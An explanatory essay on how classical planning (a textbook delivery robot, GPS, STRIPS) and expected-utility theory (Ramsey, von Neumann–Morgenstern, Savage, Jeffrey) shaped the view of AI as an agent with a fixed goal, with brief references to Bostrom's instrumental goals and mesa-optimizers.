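# How classical planning and decision theory shaped the picture of AI as an agent with a fixed goal

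## A goal, a world model and a search that joins them

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often describe an intelligent machine as an *agent*, a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Two fields supplied much of the detail. Decision theory, developed by economists, mathematicians and philosophers, studies how to choose well when the results are uncertain. Classical planning, a branch of AI, builds programs that find a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. Together they suggest an agent with three components: a way of ranking outcomes, knowledge of how the world responds to actions, and a procedure that uses this knowledge to find actions with highly ranked outcomes. Much writing on the dangers of advanced AI adopts this description and also assumes that the agent has one ultimate goal, which nothing inside the agent ever changes.

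### A robot with a map and a destination

The components are easy to see in a delivery robot, a stock example in AI teaching. *An Autonomous Delivery Robot*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes one that carries parcels and coffee around an office building. The robot's map and its goals are separate inputs. The map is part of the knowledge that the designer supplies in advance, while the goals and preferences concern what to deliver and when. The other two kinds of input are past experience and observations from cameras and other sensors.

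Suppose a small building has a mail room, a corridor, a laboratory, a kitchen and an office. The corridor connects to the mail room (10 metres), the kitchen (20 metres) and the office (25 metres), and the kitchen connects to the office (8 metres). The robot can travel these routes in both directions. A short cut runs from the corridor to the laboratory (5 metres) and on to the kitchen (another 5 metres). The textbook's robot can push doors but not pull them, so it can use the short cut only in that direction.

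The robot is in the mail room with a parcel for the office. Its route finder starts from the mail room and extends routes one step at a time. The only exit leads to the corridor, where the routes branch to the laboratory, the kitchen and the office. The route finder extends each branch until it reaches the office, and drops any branch that returns to a place already on it. It finds three complete routes and chooses the shortest, all before the robot moves. *Searching for Solutions*, a chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes this kind of search, a computation inside the agent over an internal representation, from the kind in which a robot lifts up cushions to find the keys.

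| Destination | Laboratory door | Complete routes | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Unlocked | 28 m, 35 m, 38 m | Through the laboratory and the kitchen |
| Kitchen | Unlocked | 20 m, 30 m, 43 m | Through the laboratory |
| Office | Locked | 35 m, 38 m | Straight along the corridor |

In the middle row, a user has changed the destination, but the map is the same as in the top row. In the bottom row, the destination is still "office", but someone has locked the laboratory and deleted one link from the map. Both changes alter the robot's behaviour.

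A *goal*, or objective, is whatever ranks a system's choices. The robot's goal is the destination plus the rule that shorter routes are better. A *world model* is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, or what would happen after each available action. The robot's world model is its map. *Search* means generating possible actions or plans, predicting their results and comparing those results. A goal and a world model are *separable* when someone can replace either without changing the other.

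The robot's goal and its world model are separable only for goals that the model can represent. The textbook's formal statement of the problem, in *State Spaces*, has six items: a set of states, a start state, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the new state after an action, a test that is true of goal states, and a criterion for the quality of a solution. The goal test applies to states, so it can use only distinctions that the states contain. In the textbook's version of parcel delivery, the states leave out the battery level, the colour of the floor and whether a parcel is fragile. A user can therefore swap "office" for "kitchen", but an order to deliver the parcel unbroken would require a richer model. Replacing "shortest" with "quickest" would also require one, because the quickest route depends on traffic and roadworks, which a plain map of distances omits.

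Rooms in the textbook's building need keys, so if the office is locked and its key is in the kitchen, a search over a map that records keys will return a plan that visits the kitchen first. Reaching the office is the robot's *terminal goal*, which it pursues for its own sake, and fetching the key is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues because the key helps it reach another goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls these final and intermediary goals, and much of his argument about dangerous machines concerns intermediary goals that many different final goals would share. The same task can be either kind of goal. One of the textbook's sample orders is to deliver coffee and always have power, which makes charging the battery part of the terminal goal. If the order were only to deliver coffee, a search that looks far enough ahead would still include trips to the charger,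 because the robot cannot deliver coffee with a flat battery. Watching the robot charge would therefore not reveal which kind of goal it was pursuing.

A *fixed objective* is a goal that the system cannot change as it runs. The route finder's destination is fixed in this sense because the program reads it but has no instruction for writing a new one, although a user can change it. *Computational Intelligence* (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998) presents a delivery robot that receives a plan, which is a list of named locations to visit in order. The robot's controller stores its current target position as goal_pos and updates it each time the robot arrives at a location and moves on to the next. The list itself comes from outside, so whether the robot's goal is fixed depends on whether "goal" means the current target or the list.

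### Containing a goal and behaving as if there were one

The robot could instead have no route finder, map or destination, only four rules: go from the mail room to the corridor, from the corridor to the laboratory, from the laboratory to the kitchen, and from the kitchen to the office. It would deliver the parcel by the same 28-metre route, and an onlooker would describe both robots as trying to reach the office by the shortest way.

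The account correctly describes what both robots do on an ordinary day, but it correctly describes the inner workings of only the robot with the route finder. If the laboratory is locked, the rule-following robot keeps pushing at the door, and it has no entry that a user could change from "office" to "kitchen". Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a different textbook, make the same contrast using an automated taxi. A taxi that runs on condition–action rules, such as braking when the car in front brakes, works because the designer has computed the right action in advance. Its rules for turning serve a single destination, so a new destination means replacing them all. A taxi with an explicit goal needs only the new address. If it starts to rain, that taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work, and every relevant behaviour adjusts, whereas the designer of the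 rule-based taxi would have to rewrite many rules.

An *as-if description* explains a system's behaviour in terms of goals and beliefs without making any claim about its internal parts. People often confuse such descriptions with claims about parts, partly because the wording is so similar. Russell and Norvig write that one can describe any rational agent as possessing a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and in the next sentence discuss an agent that possesses an explicit one. Only an explicit utility function is a component that an engineer could find and edit.

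The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of as-if description in *True Believers* (1981), where he called the method the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. The method works on people nearly all the time. It also works on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler, Dennett writes, "as soon as it comes to believe the room has reached the desired temperature".

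Only some of this corresponds to parts of the device. A simple thermostat has a sensor, a setting and a switch. The desire in Dennett's sentence corresponds to the setting, which anyone can change by turning the dial, and the belief about the room corresponds roughly to the sensor's state. Nothing in the device corresponds to the belief that running the boiler warms the room, though an observer will want to credit it with that belief too. It does not predict the effect of heating or compare heating with leaving the boiler off. Dennett points out that with other attachments the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The thermostat has a goal, in a minimal sense, but no world model and no search.

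It is easy to describe a thing as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. If we credit it with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. He disqualifies the lectern because the description gives its audience no predictive power that they lacked before. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make a similar point with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but the cap itself does no searching. One can always construct an objective that the cap maximises, by assigning 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else, but this objective is useless. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a test of unity, by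 which talk of wanting food is justified when an animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. The thermostat does badly on this test because one mechanism explains everything it does.

It is harder to say what we can learn about the inside of a complicated system from a *good* as-if description, but Dennett thinks we can learn something. As a device gains more senses and more ways of acting, fewer internal arrangements could produce its behaviour, so successful prediction limits how the device could work. Listing every response in a table also stops being practical. For the five-place building, a table with an entry for each combination of current place, different destination and state of the laboratory door needs only 40 entries and would match the route finder move for move. Russell and Norvig rule out such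 a table for a taxi with a camera. Dennett argues that the brain, being finite, must use some compact scheme of representation, and that nobody has thought of a plausible alternative to one resembling a language. He has no doubt that people's behaviour shows a real pattern of beliefs and desires, but he treats the existence of a matching pattern inside the brain as a further hypothesis, and considers the reasons for it "not overwhelming".

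Even if the further hypothesis is true, it supports only compact internal representation of some kind. It does not establish that the representation keeps the system's goal separate from its beliefs, still less that the goal stays constant. Hubinger and colleagues do define an *optimizer* by its internal structure, requiring it to search through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. But they say in a footnote that they assume search is enough to yield coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

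For many purposes none of this matters, because an as-if description that has worked so far will usually keep working in similar conditions. But risk arguments are about powerful systems in conditions that nobody has yet observed. The two robots behave identically until someone locks the laboratory door, and predicting what each will do then requires knowing whether it has an internal map and destination.

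### Systems that nobody designed from the inside

A designer decided where everything went in the robots and the thermostat. A *trained system* is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers choose the general layout of the arithmetic, a scoring rule and a learning algorithm, but they don't set the parameters by hand. The algorithm, typically a form of gradient descent, runs the network on examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the score, makes those changes and repeats the process many times.

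Suppose engineers train a network in a simulated copy of the building to steer the delivery robot, with a score of 1 for reaching the office and 0 otherwise. The trained network turns camera images into steering commands that bring the robot to the office. The scoring rule is part of the training program, and, as Hubinger and colleagues stress, the network's output no longer depends on it once training is finished. The engineers could delete the rule without affecting the robot. The network's parameters might encode something like the four rules. They might instead encode a map, a stored destination and a route finder, in which case the network would be what Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. They might also do something in between that has no convenient name. As long as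 the laboratory stays unlocked, all of these would earn the same score, so the score would not lead the learning algorithm to favor any of them.

Engineers can build some of this structure into a network. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a network whose architecture includes a tree search over its own learned representation of the environment. Engineers can also supply a goal, such as a destination, as an input and vary it during training so that users can change it later, but training still determines how the network uses that input.

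### Four questions about any design

The robot, the thermostat and the trained network differ in ways that the word "goal" hides. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. Where does the goal sit: in a named part of the system, spread through its rules or parameters, or only in an outsider's description?
2. Who sets it?
3. Can the system change it in the course of its own running?
4. Can someone swap it for another goal while the world model stays the same?

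The robot with the route finder keeps its destination in memory. A user sets the destination and can swap it for any other place on the map, but the route finder cannot change it. Writers on AI risk drew their picture of an agent from expected-utility theory, the early planning programs, game players, agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions, the textbook rational agent, and AIXI, a mathematical idealisation with unlimited computing power. These designs differ from the robot and from one another in where the goal is kept, who sets it, whether the agent can change it, and whether a user can replace it with any other.

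## Expected utility: how preferences are split into beliefs and values

The delivery robot's map listed the exact result of every move, so its goal only had to rank routes. When results are uncertain, a choice depends on both how likely the agent thinks each result is and how much it wants that result. Suppose an office worker is deciding which way the robot should bring a hot coffee from the mail room. The laboratory route delivers it hot if the door is unlocked, but cold if the door is locked and the robot has to turn back. The corridor route always delivers it lukewarm. If she chooses the laboratory, she may be fairly sure that the door is unlocked, or she may doubt it but want hot coffee badly enough to take the chance.

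Expected-utility theory is the standard way to separate beliefs from values. Its probabilities correspond roughly to the robot's map, and its utility function corresponds to the destination.

### Ramsey's measurement of belief and desire

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, showed how to recover both beliefs and values from choices in his essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. Philosophers call this problem the simultaneous determination of belief and desire. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains that his solution begins with conditional prospects, which are offers of the form "this if such-and-such is true, and that if it is not".

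Ramsey first looks for a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half and whose truth matters to her only because it determines what she gets. A coin toss usually works. The office worker prefers hot coffee to cold. If she is indifferent between "hot if heads, cold if tails" and "cold if heads, hot if tails", she must think heads and tails equally likely, since otherwise she would want the hot coffee on the more likely side. This step requires no numbers for her desires, only that she prefers hot to cold.

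The coin then serves as an instrument for measuring value. If she is indifferent between lukewarm coffee for certain and a toss between hot and cold, lukewarm lies exactly halfway between them. Finding further halfway points produces a scale. With the scale in hand, Ramsey can measure her belief in any other proposition, such as that the caretaker is in today. He looks for an outcome that she values exactly as much as "hot if the caretaker is in, cold if not". If that outcome is lukewarm coffee, her degree of belief is

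(u(lukewarm) − u(cold)) / (u(hot) − u(cold)),

where u is the value on the scale. If lukewarm sits three fifths of the way from cold to hot, she believes to degree three fifths that the caretaker is in.

### The axioms and a lottery

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, simplified the problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered lotteries with known probabilities, like bets on a fair roulette wheel, which leaves only the utilities to find. In their modern textbook form, the axioms on an agent's preferences among lotteries are:

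- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a mixture of A with any third lottery C is better than a mixture of B with C in the same proportions.

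Many decision theorists relax completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most of them follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and ask only that an agent could fill any gaps in its preferences without violating the other requirements.

A proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility is a *representation theorem*. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's case, an agent that satisfies the four axioms ranks lotteries exactly as some utility function u would rank them by the formula

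EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(outcome of a in s),

where a is an option, the sum runs over the possible states s, and p(s) is the probability of each state. For a lottery, the states are the ways the draw can turn out.

To elicit the office worker's utilities, we set u(hot) = 1 and u(cold) = 0 and offer her a choice between lukewarm coffee for certain and a lottery between hot and cold. She prefers lukewarm to a 50% chance of hot, but would give it up for a 70% chance. Continuity implies that she is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 60%, then u(lukewarm) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

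That number predicts choices she has not yet made. Suppose she must choose between a 50% chance of lukewarm coffee and a one-in-three chance of hot coffee, with cold coffee otherwise in both cases. By independence, she can replace the lukewarm coffee with the 60% lottery she finds equally good, which turns the first option into a 30% chance of hot coffee. She should therefore take the second. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Utilities of 10, 22 and 30 for cold, lukewarm and hot rank every lottery the same way as 0, 0.6 and 1.

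The procedure does not separate how much she enjoys lukewarm coffee from her attitude to risk, so 0.6 does not measure enjoyment alone. Someone who enjoyed lukewarm coffee only half as much as hot coffee, and who also disliked gambling, might be indifferent at the same 60%.

Some people's behaviour also does not fit the axioms. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) offered people a choice between receiving 2,400 in money for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most took the certain sum, but most also preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from each option. With u(nothing) = 0, the first choice requires 0.34 u(2,400) to exceed 0.33 u(2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Meacham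 and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, cite findings of this kind as evidence that people reliably violate the axioms. The theorem does not give such people a utility function.

In a program that implements the expected utility formula, the probabilities p and utilities u are separable. The theorem instead derives p and u from choices, and there the separation is much less secure.

### Savage's probabilities and the assumption behind them

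Outside games of chance, agents rarely know the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), showed how to derive these from preferences too. His agent ranks *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Sending the robot through the laboratory is an act that gives hot coffee if the door is unlocked and cold coffee if it is locked. The ranking must also cover acts that nobody would have reason to offer, such as one that gives hot coffee only if the door is locked.

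Choices between bets on the same prize reveal beliefs. If the office worker would rather win a prize when the door is unlocked than when it is locked, Savage infers that she thinks it more likely to be unlocked. Bets on a die can measure how likely she thinks it is. Suppose she is indifferent between bets on any of the die's six faces, and also between a bet on "unlocked" and a bet on four of the faces. Her probability that the door is unlocked is then 4/6, or 2/3. The laboratory route has an expected utility of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0, or about 0.67, and the corridor has 0.6, so she chooses the laboratory.

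This assumes that the prize is worth the same to her in both states. Suppose visitors are in the building whenever the laboratory is unlocked, and she cares twice as much about the temperature of the coffee on those days. She might then prefer to bet on "unlocked" even if she thinks the two states are equally likely.

| Act | If unlocked | If locked | Expected utility: unlocked has probability 2/3, same utilities in both states | Expected utility: unlocked has probability 1/2, utilities doubled when unlocked |
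|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory route | Hot | Cold | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Corridor route | Lukewarm | Lukewarm | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Hot only if locked | Cold | Hot | 0.33 | 0.5 |

For the corridor, the last column is 1/2 × 1.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.9. Every figure in that column is 1.5 times the one next to it, so both columns rank the acts in the same order. The same holds for any other act. One can multiply the utilities in each state by any positive number, divide that state's probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Every product of probability and utility then changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Multiplying the utilities for "unlocked" by 20 instead of 2 would lower its probability to 1/11, and she would still make the same choices.

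Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only among descriptions that keep utility the same in every state. His axioms require her to prefer hot to cold in each state, which she does in both columns. She meets this requirement even though she cares more in one state than in the other.

Holding utility constant across states does not always determine a person's probabilities, because the result can depend on what counts as the same prize. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in a slump and 200 yen in a boom, and a traveller is indifferent between winning a dollar if there is a slump and winning a dollar if there is a boom. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, she thinks them equally likely. If a yen is worth the same to her in both, she must think the slump twice as likely, because she is indifferent between 100 yen in a slump and 200 yen in a boom (assuming the sums are small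 enough that utility rises in proportion to money).

Some philosophers have treated theorems like Savage's as showing what rational belief and desire must be. Meacham and Weisberg report the objection that rationality would then require people to have utilities that do not depend on the state of the world, which is implausible because an umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain.

### Jeffrey's version

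If an umbrella's value depends on the weather, one response is to redescribe the outcome as "a dry walk", which may be worth the same in any weather. Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (first published in 1965) goes further and drops the division into acts, states and outcomes. Instead, the agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome each one as news. The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could come true, weighted by the probability of each given that the proposition is true.

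This fits ordinary thinking well, but it separates belief from value less cleanly. The table gives an example with three propositions, that the coffee will be hot, that it will be lukewarm and that it will be cold. It shows two assignments of probability and desirability that rank these propositions and their combinations identically.

| News | Desirability if cold, lukewarm and hot have probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Desirability if they have probabilities 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
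|---|---|---|
| Hot | 1 | 2/3 |
| Lukewarm or hot | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| Lukewarm | 0 | 0 |
| Cold or hot | 0 | 0 |
| Cold or lukewarm | −1/3 | −2/5 |
| Cold | −1 | −2 |

On the first assignment, the office worker thinks hot and cold coffee are equally likely. On the second, she thinks hot is three times as likely as cold. If d is a proposition's desirability in the first column, multiplying its probability by 1 + d/2 and dividing its desirability by the same amount gives the second assignment. The desirability of "cold or lukewarm", for example, goes from −1/3 to (−1/3) ÷ (5/6) = −2/5. The preference order stays the same because d/(1 + d/2) increases with d over the range in the table.

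Jeffrey's theorem needs a far richer set of propositions than these, but the same kind of transformation applies. The probabilities are unique only if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Otherwise, even a complete record of the agent's preferences may not determine which of two events she thinks more likely.

### One ranking at one time

The axioms do not require preferences to stay the same over time. Suppose that on Monday the office worker is indifferent between lukewarm coffee and a 60% chance of hot coffee, and that on Tuesday she is indifferent between lukewarm coffee and an 80% chance of hot coffee. If her preferences satisfy the axioms on each day, the theorem gives lukewarm coffee a utility of 0.6 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday.

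An experimenter who asks about a subject's preferences over several days has to assume that the subject's ranking stays the same. If the subject prefers tea to coffee on Monday, coffee to water on Tuesday and water to tea on Wednesday, these answers violate transitivity only if they all express one ranking. Treating outcomes as whole histories of the world changes little, because the subject's ranking of histories can also change from day to day.

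Learning raises the same issue. When the office worker hears that the laboratory is probably locked, she switches to the corridor. The natural explanation, that her probabilities changed and her utilities did not, does not follow from the theorem. The theorem gives a p and a u both before and after the news, but it does not require the two utility functions to match. The usual rule for learning from evidence, which revises p and keeps u fixed, is a further assumption. Her choices do not establish it either, since she could be less willing to bet on "unlocked" because she thinks it less likely or because hot coffee matters less to her on days when the laboratory is unlocked.

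Expected-utility theory assumes a fixed preference ranking, so it gives no reason to expect that an agent's ranking will stay fixed. Arguments that an agent with shifting preferences could be drained of its money (a "money pump"), and that advanced AI must therefore become coherent, rely on additional premises. Extending the theory to decisions over many steps also requires additional premises, including a rule for combining utility across time.

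### Bookkeeping or states of mind

*On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) distinguishes two readings of p and u. Most philosophers take them to be psychologically real, as degrees of confidence and strengths of desire. Most economists take them to represent an agent's preferences, so that "she maximises expected utility" means only that her preferences have a certain pattern. The economists' reading is an as-if description that applies equally to the robot with a route finder and the robot with four rules.

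Meacham and Weisberg argue against treating the theorem as a guide to the mind. They point out that one can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, though it is not one: "Representation is one thing, reality is another". In another example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and satisfies the axioms. If he acquired the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but somehow kept all his old preferences, the theorem would assign him the same p and u as before, though p would no longer match his beliefs and u would no longer match his desires.

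The same preferences can also result from quite different beliefs, combined with utilities by a different rule. Meacham and Weisberg give the function f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 into scores of 0, 2 and 8. An agent could hold its beliefs as these scores, which break the laws of probability, and weight each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2). These weights equal the original probabilities, so the agent would make the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser.

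Their best argument for caring about the difference concerns explanation. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. One could still claim that they maximise expected utility by assuming that they get a special satisfaction from large percentage discounts. But if every bias and impulse goes into the utility function, utility becomes "the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and any choice would count as maximising it. We could then never say that someone acted against what they valued, as people say of a dieter who gives in to temptation. Psychologists instead treat biases as interfering with people's pursuit of what they want. Okasha agrees that the psychological reading is better for describing and explaining behaviour.

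He concludes that advice on how to choose needs the economists' reading, and the coffee lottery suggests why. Suppose psychologists could measure enjoyment directly and found that the office worker enjoys lukewarm coffee exactly half as much as hot. She still refuses to trade lukewarm coffee for a 55% chance of hot. If utility is enjoyment, she has failed to maximise its expected value. But she has broken none of the axioms, which don't mention averaging enjoyment, so the theorem gives her no reason to change. If her utility for lukewarm coffee is instead the 0.6 that her choices reveal, her refusal is correct. The economists' reading thus keeps the advice tied to the axioms that are supposed to justify it. It also applies to firms and machines without any assumption about what goes on inside them.

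Meacham and Weisberg reply that this advice amounts to "satisfy the axioms", which was already the premise, so the theorem adds nothing. It can also be too permissive. They imagine Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the malt whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. If all that matters is that some expected-utility maximiser would have made his choices, Jones has done nothing irrational. Meacham and Weisberg propose defending the theory's norms as people defend ethical claims, by weighing arguments and intuitions about cases. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also denies that the probabilities constructed from preferences must be the agent's degrees of belief. Easwaran would start from probabilities justified by their closeness to the truth and use them to derive norms for preference.

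Some philosophers still defend the economists' side of the dispute. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices in terms of beliefs and desires should read the theory's preferences behaviourally. Beck (2024), however, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects recent attempts by philosophers to revive the view that preferences are fundamentally patterns of choice. Ramsey also moved between readings. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929, he replaced the psychological account of probability in his earlier essay with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

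The philosopher Lyle Zynda (2000) suggested a compromise, treating different representations of the same preferences as different notations for one state of mind, so that only the features they share are real. On this view, it could be a fact that someone thinks rain likelier than snow, but not that she thinks it twice as likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that how much likelier one thing seems than another helps explain behavior. A person asked to stake a prize either on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien answers at once, but hesitates when the choice is between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. One option is more likely in both cases, so the difference in hesitation presumably comes from how much more likely it is.

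*Realism and representations in decision theory* builds on Zynda's idea but develops a test for when two representations amount to the same thing. It finds that some representations with identical preferences are psychologically different. State-dependent utilities are among the cases it covers. The two columns for the laboratory door show how such a difference could matter. Someone who gives "unlocked" a probability of 2/3 should be more surprised to find the door locked than someone who gives it 1/2 and cares twice as much about what happens on unlocked days, even though both would send the robot the same way every time.

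## Means-ends analysis and planning toward a goal state, from GPS to STRIPS

Expected-utility theory ranks options that someone has already listed. The office worker had two routes to compare, and the axioms do not explain how she thought of them. In proving a theorem or planning a journey with many stages, the hard part is finding even one option that works. Early AI researchers concentrated on finding one, and they simplified the ranking of outcomes to whether a state meets the goal.

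### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) describe the General Problem Solver (GPS) in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*. In their research on human thinking, they had asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and they built GPS to follow the students' steps as closely as possible.

GPS handles problems that can be stated in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves, while in logic they are formulas and rules of inference. GPS also needs a list of *differences*, the ways two objects can fail to match, and a table of which operators affect which differences.

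GPS mainly uses *means-ends analysis*. It finds a difference between the present situation and the desired one, then looks for something that reduces it. Newell and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he can telephone the shop to say he needs one. Bostrom later made skill at means-ends reasoning part of his definition of intelligence.

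GPS carries out this reasoning with three types of goal:

- *Transform* object a into object b. GPS compares the two. If they match, the goal is met. If not, it takes the most important difference and sets up a goal of reducing it. Once that produces a new object c, GPS sets up a goal of transforming c into b.
- *Reduce* a difference between a and b. GPS looks up the difference in the table, takes an operator listed there and sets up a goal of applying it to a.
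- *Apply* an operator to a. GPS compares a with the form that the operator accepts. If a fits, GPS produces the result. If not, it sets up a goal of transforming a into something that fits.

In one run, GPS had to turn R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R. The dot means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⊃ means "if … then", so the program had to get from "R, and if not P then Q" to "Q or P, and R". Goal 1 is to transform the first formula into the second. The position of R differs, since it is on the left in the first formula and on the right in the second. Goal 2 is to reduce that difference, and the table lists a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". Goal 3 is to apply the rule, and goal 4 is to check that the formula has the right form for it. The result is (¬P ⊃ Q)·R.

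Goal 5 is to transform this new formula into the target. The left part contains ⊃ where the target has ∨, and goal 6 is to reduce that difference. The first rule listed in the table turns an "or" into a negated "and". The left part is not an "or", so GPS would first have to change its connective, which is the difference it is trying to remove. The designers ranked the differences by difficulty, and GPS rejects a subgoal when its difference is no easier than the one it came from. GPS therefore tries the next rule, which rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B". Two negations cancel, leaving (P ∨ Q)·R. Another swap, inside the left part, gives the target, and at goal 16 GPS finds no difference left.

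*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) traces a later version of GPS through the same problem. This version uses only ten goals because it discards unsuitable rules earlier and checks whether a formula fits a rule without setting up a separate goal. When the tenth goal succeeds, so do the transform goals above it, up to goal 1, and the program stops.

Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so Newell and colleagues added a second method, called planning. GPS strips out detail, solves the simpler problem and uses that solution as an outline for solving the original. To derive ¬(¬Q·P) from (R ⊃ ¬P)·(¬R ⊃ Q), it ignores the connectives, the negations and the order of the letters, which leaves the task of getting from (PR)(QR) to (PQ). One solution is to extract (PR), extract (QR) and then combine them through R. GPS then has to carry out these steps on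 the full formulas, which can fail. The first outline it generated for this problem did not work.

### What people had to supply

GPS was general in that its designers separated the problem-solving methods from the subject matter. In the version Newell describes, the core program took up about 4,700 words of memory and contained no facts about any subject. The information for logic took another 2,100 words, and the information for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle took 900. In that puzzle, both groups must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. After the designers supplied rules of algebra and trigonometry, the same methods could prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1, using 33 goals.

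George Ernst and Newell widened the range further in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969), which covers eleven kinds of task, including the river puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, integration, measuring water with jugs, parsing sentences, completing a series of letters and proving a theorem in predicate logic. One of the eleven, finding a walk that crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, has no solution.

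For every task, a person had to choose how to represent the objects, write the operators, state the goal, name and rank the differences, and fill in a table of which operators affected which differences. In the river puzzle, for example, someone had to recognise that only the numbers on each bank and the position of the boat matter. Newell and colleagues thought a program could easily work out the table for logic from the rules, but in the logic runs they supplied it themselves.

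GPS uses the differences and their ranking to direct its search. They are not part of the goal, which determines which formulas count as solutions, or of the world model, which determines what a rule does to a formula. A poor ranking could leave GPS unable to find a proof that its rules allow.

### STRIPS and the box in the next room

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) wanted to apply this approach to a real machine. Their robot was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers, and it pushed large boxes between rooms. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that the camera shook so much when the cart moved that people called the robot Shakey.

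Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote Shakey's planner, STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver). They described its design in a technical note before the program was finished (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970, *STRIPS*) and in a conference paper (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971, *STRIPS*). A puzzle program can store each state as a small table, but a robot's planner needs many facts about rooms, doors and objects. STRIPS therefore describes a state with a set of formulas in first-order logic, which can make statements about "all" or "some" objects. The goal is another formula. A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, tests whether the goal follows from the state's description.

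The 1970 note calls each of these descriptions a "world model". A description on its own predicts nothing, though. The predictions come from the operators, so the counterpart of the delivery robot's map is the starting description together with the operators. Each operator has three components:

- a *precondition*, a formula that must hold before the robot can take the action;
- a *delete list* of formulas that the action may make false;
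- an *add list* of formulas that the action makes true.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) work through the task of fetching a box from an adjacent room in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. The robot is in room R1. Door D1 connects R1 to R2, door D2 connects R2 to R3, and BOX1 is in R2. The goal formula is true when some x is a box and is in R1.

The two operators are GOTHRU and PUSHTHRU. GOTHRU moves the robot through a door. Its precondition is that the door connects the robot's room to the next one. It deletes the robot's old location and adds the new one. PUSHTHRU also requires an object in the same room as the robot, and it changes the location of both.

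STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the starting description and fails. It then looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue. PUSHTHRU can add "BOX1 is in R1", so its precondition becomes a subgoal. The box and the robot must be in the same room, and a door must connect that room to R1. The box is in R2 and D1 is a suitable door, but the robot is not in R2. GOTHRU can add "the robot is in R2", and its precondition already holds. STRIPS applies GOTHRU to the description, proves the precondition of PUSHTHRU from the result, and applies PUSHTHRU.

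| Formula | At the start | After GOTHRU from R1 to R2 | After PUSHTHRU from R2 to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is in R1 | True | Deleted | Added |
| The robot is in R2 | Absent | Added | Deleted |
| BOX1 is in R2 | True | Kept | Deleted |
| BOX1 is in R1 | Absent | Absent | Added |
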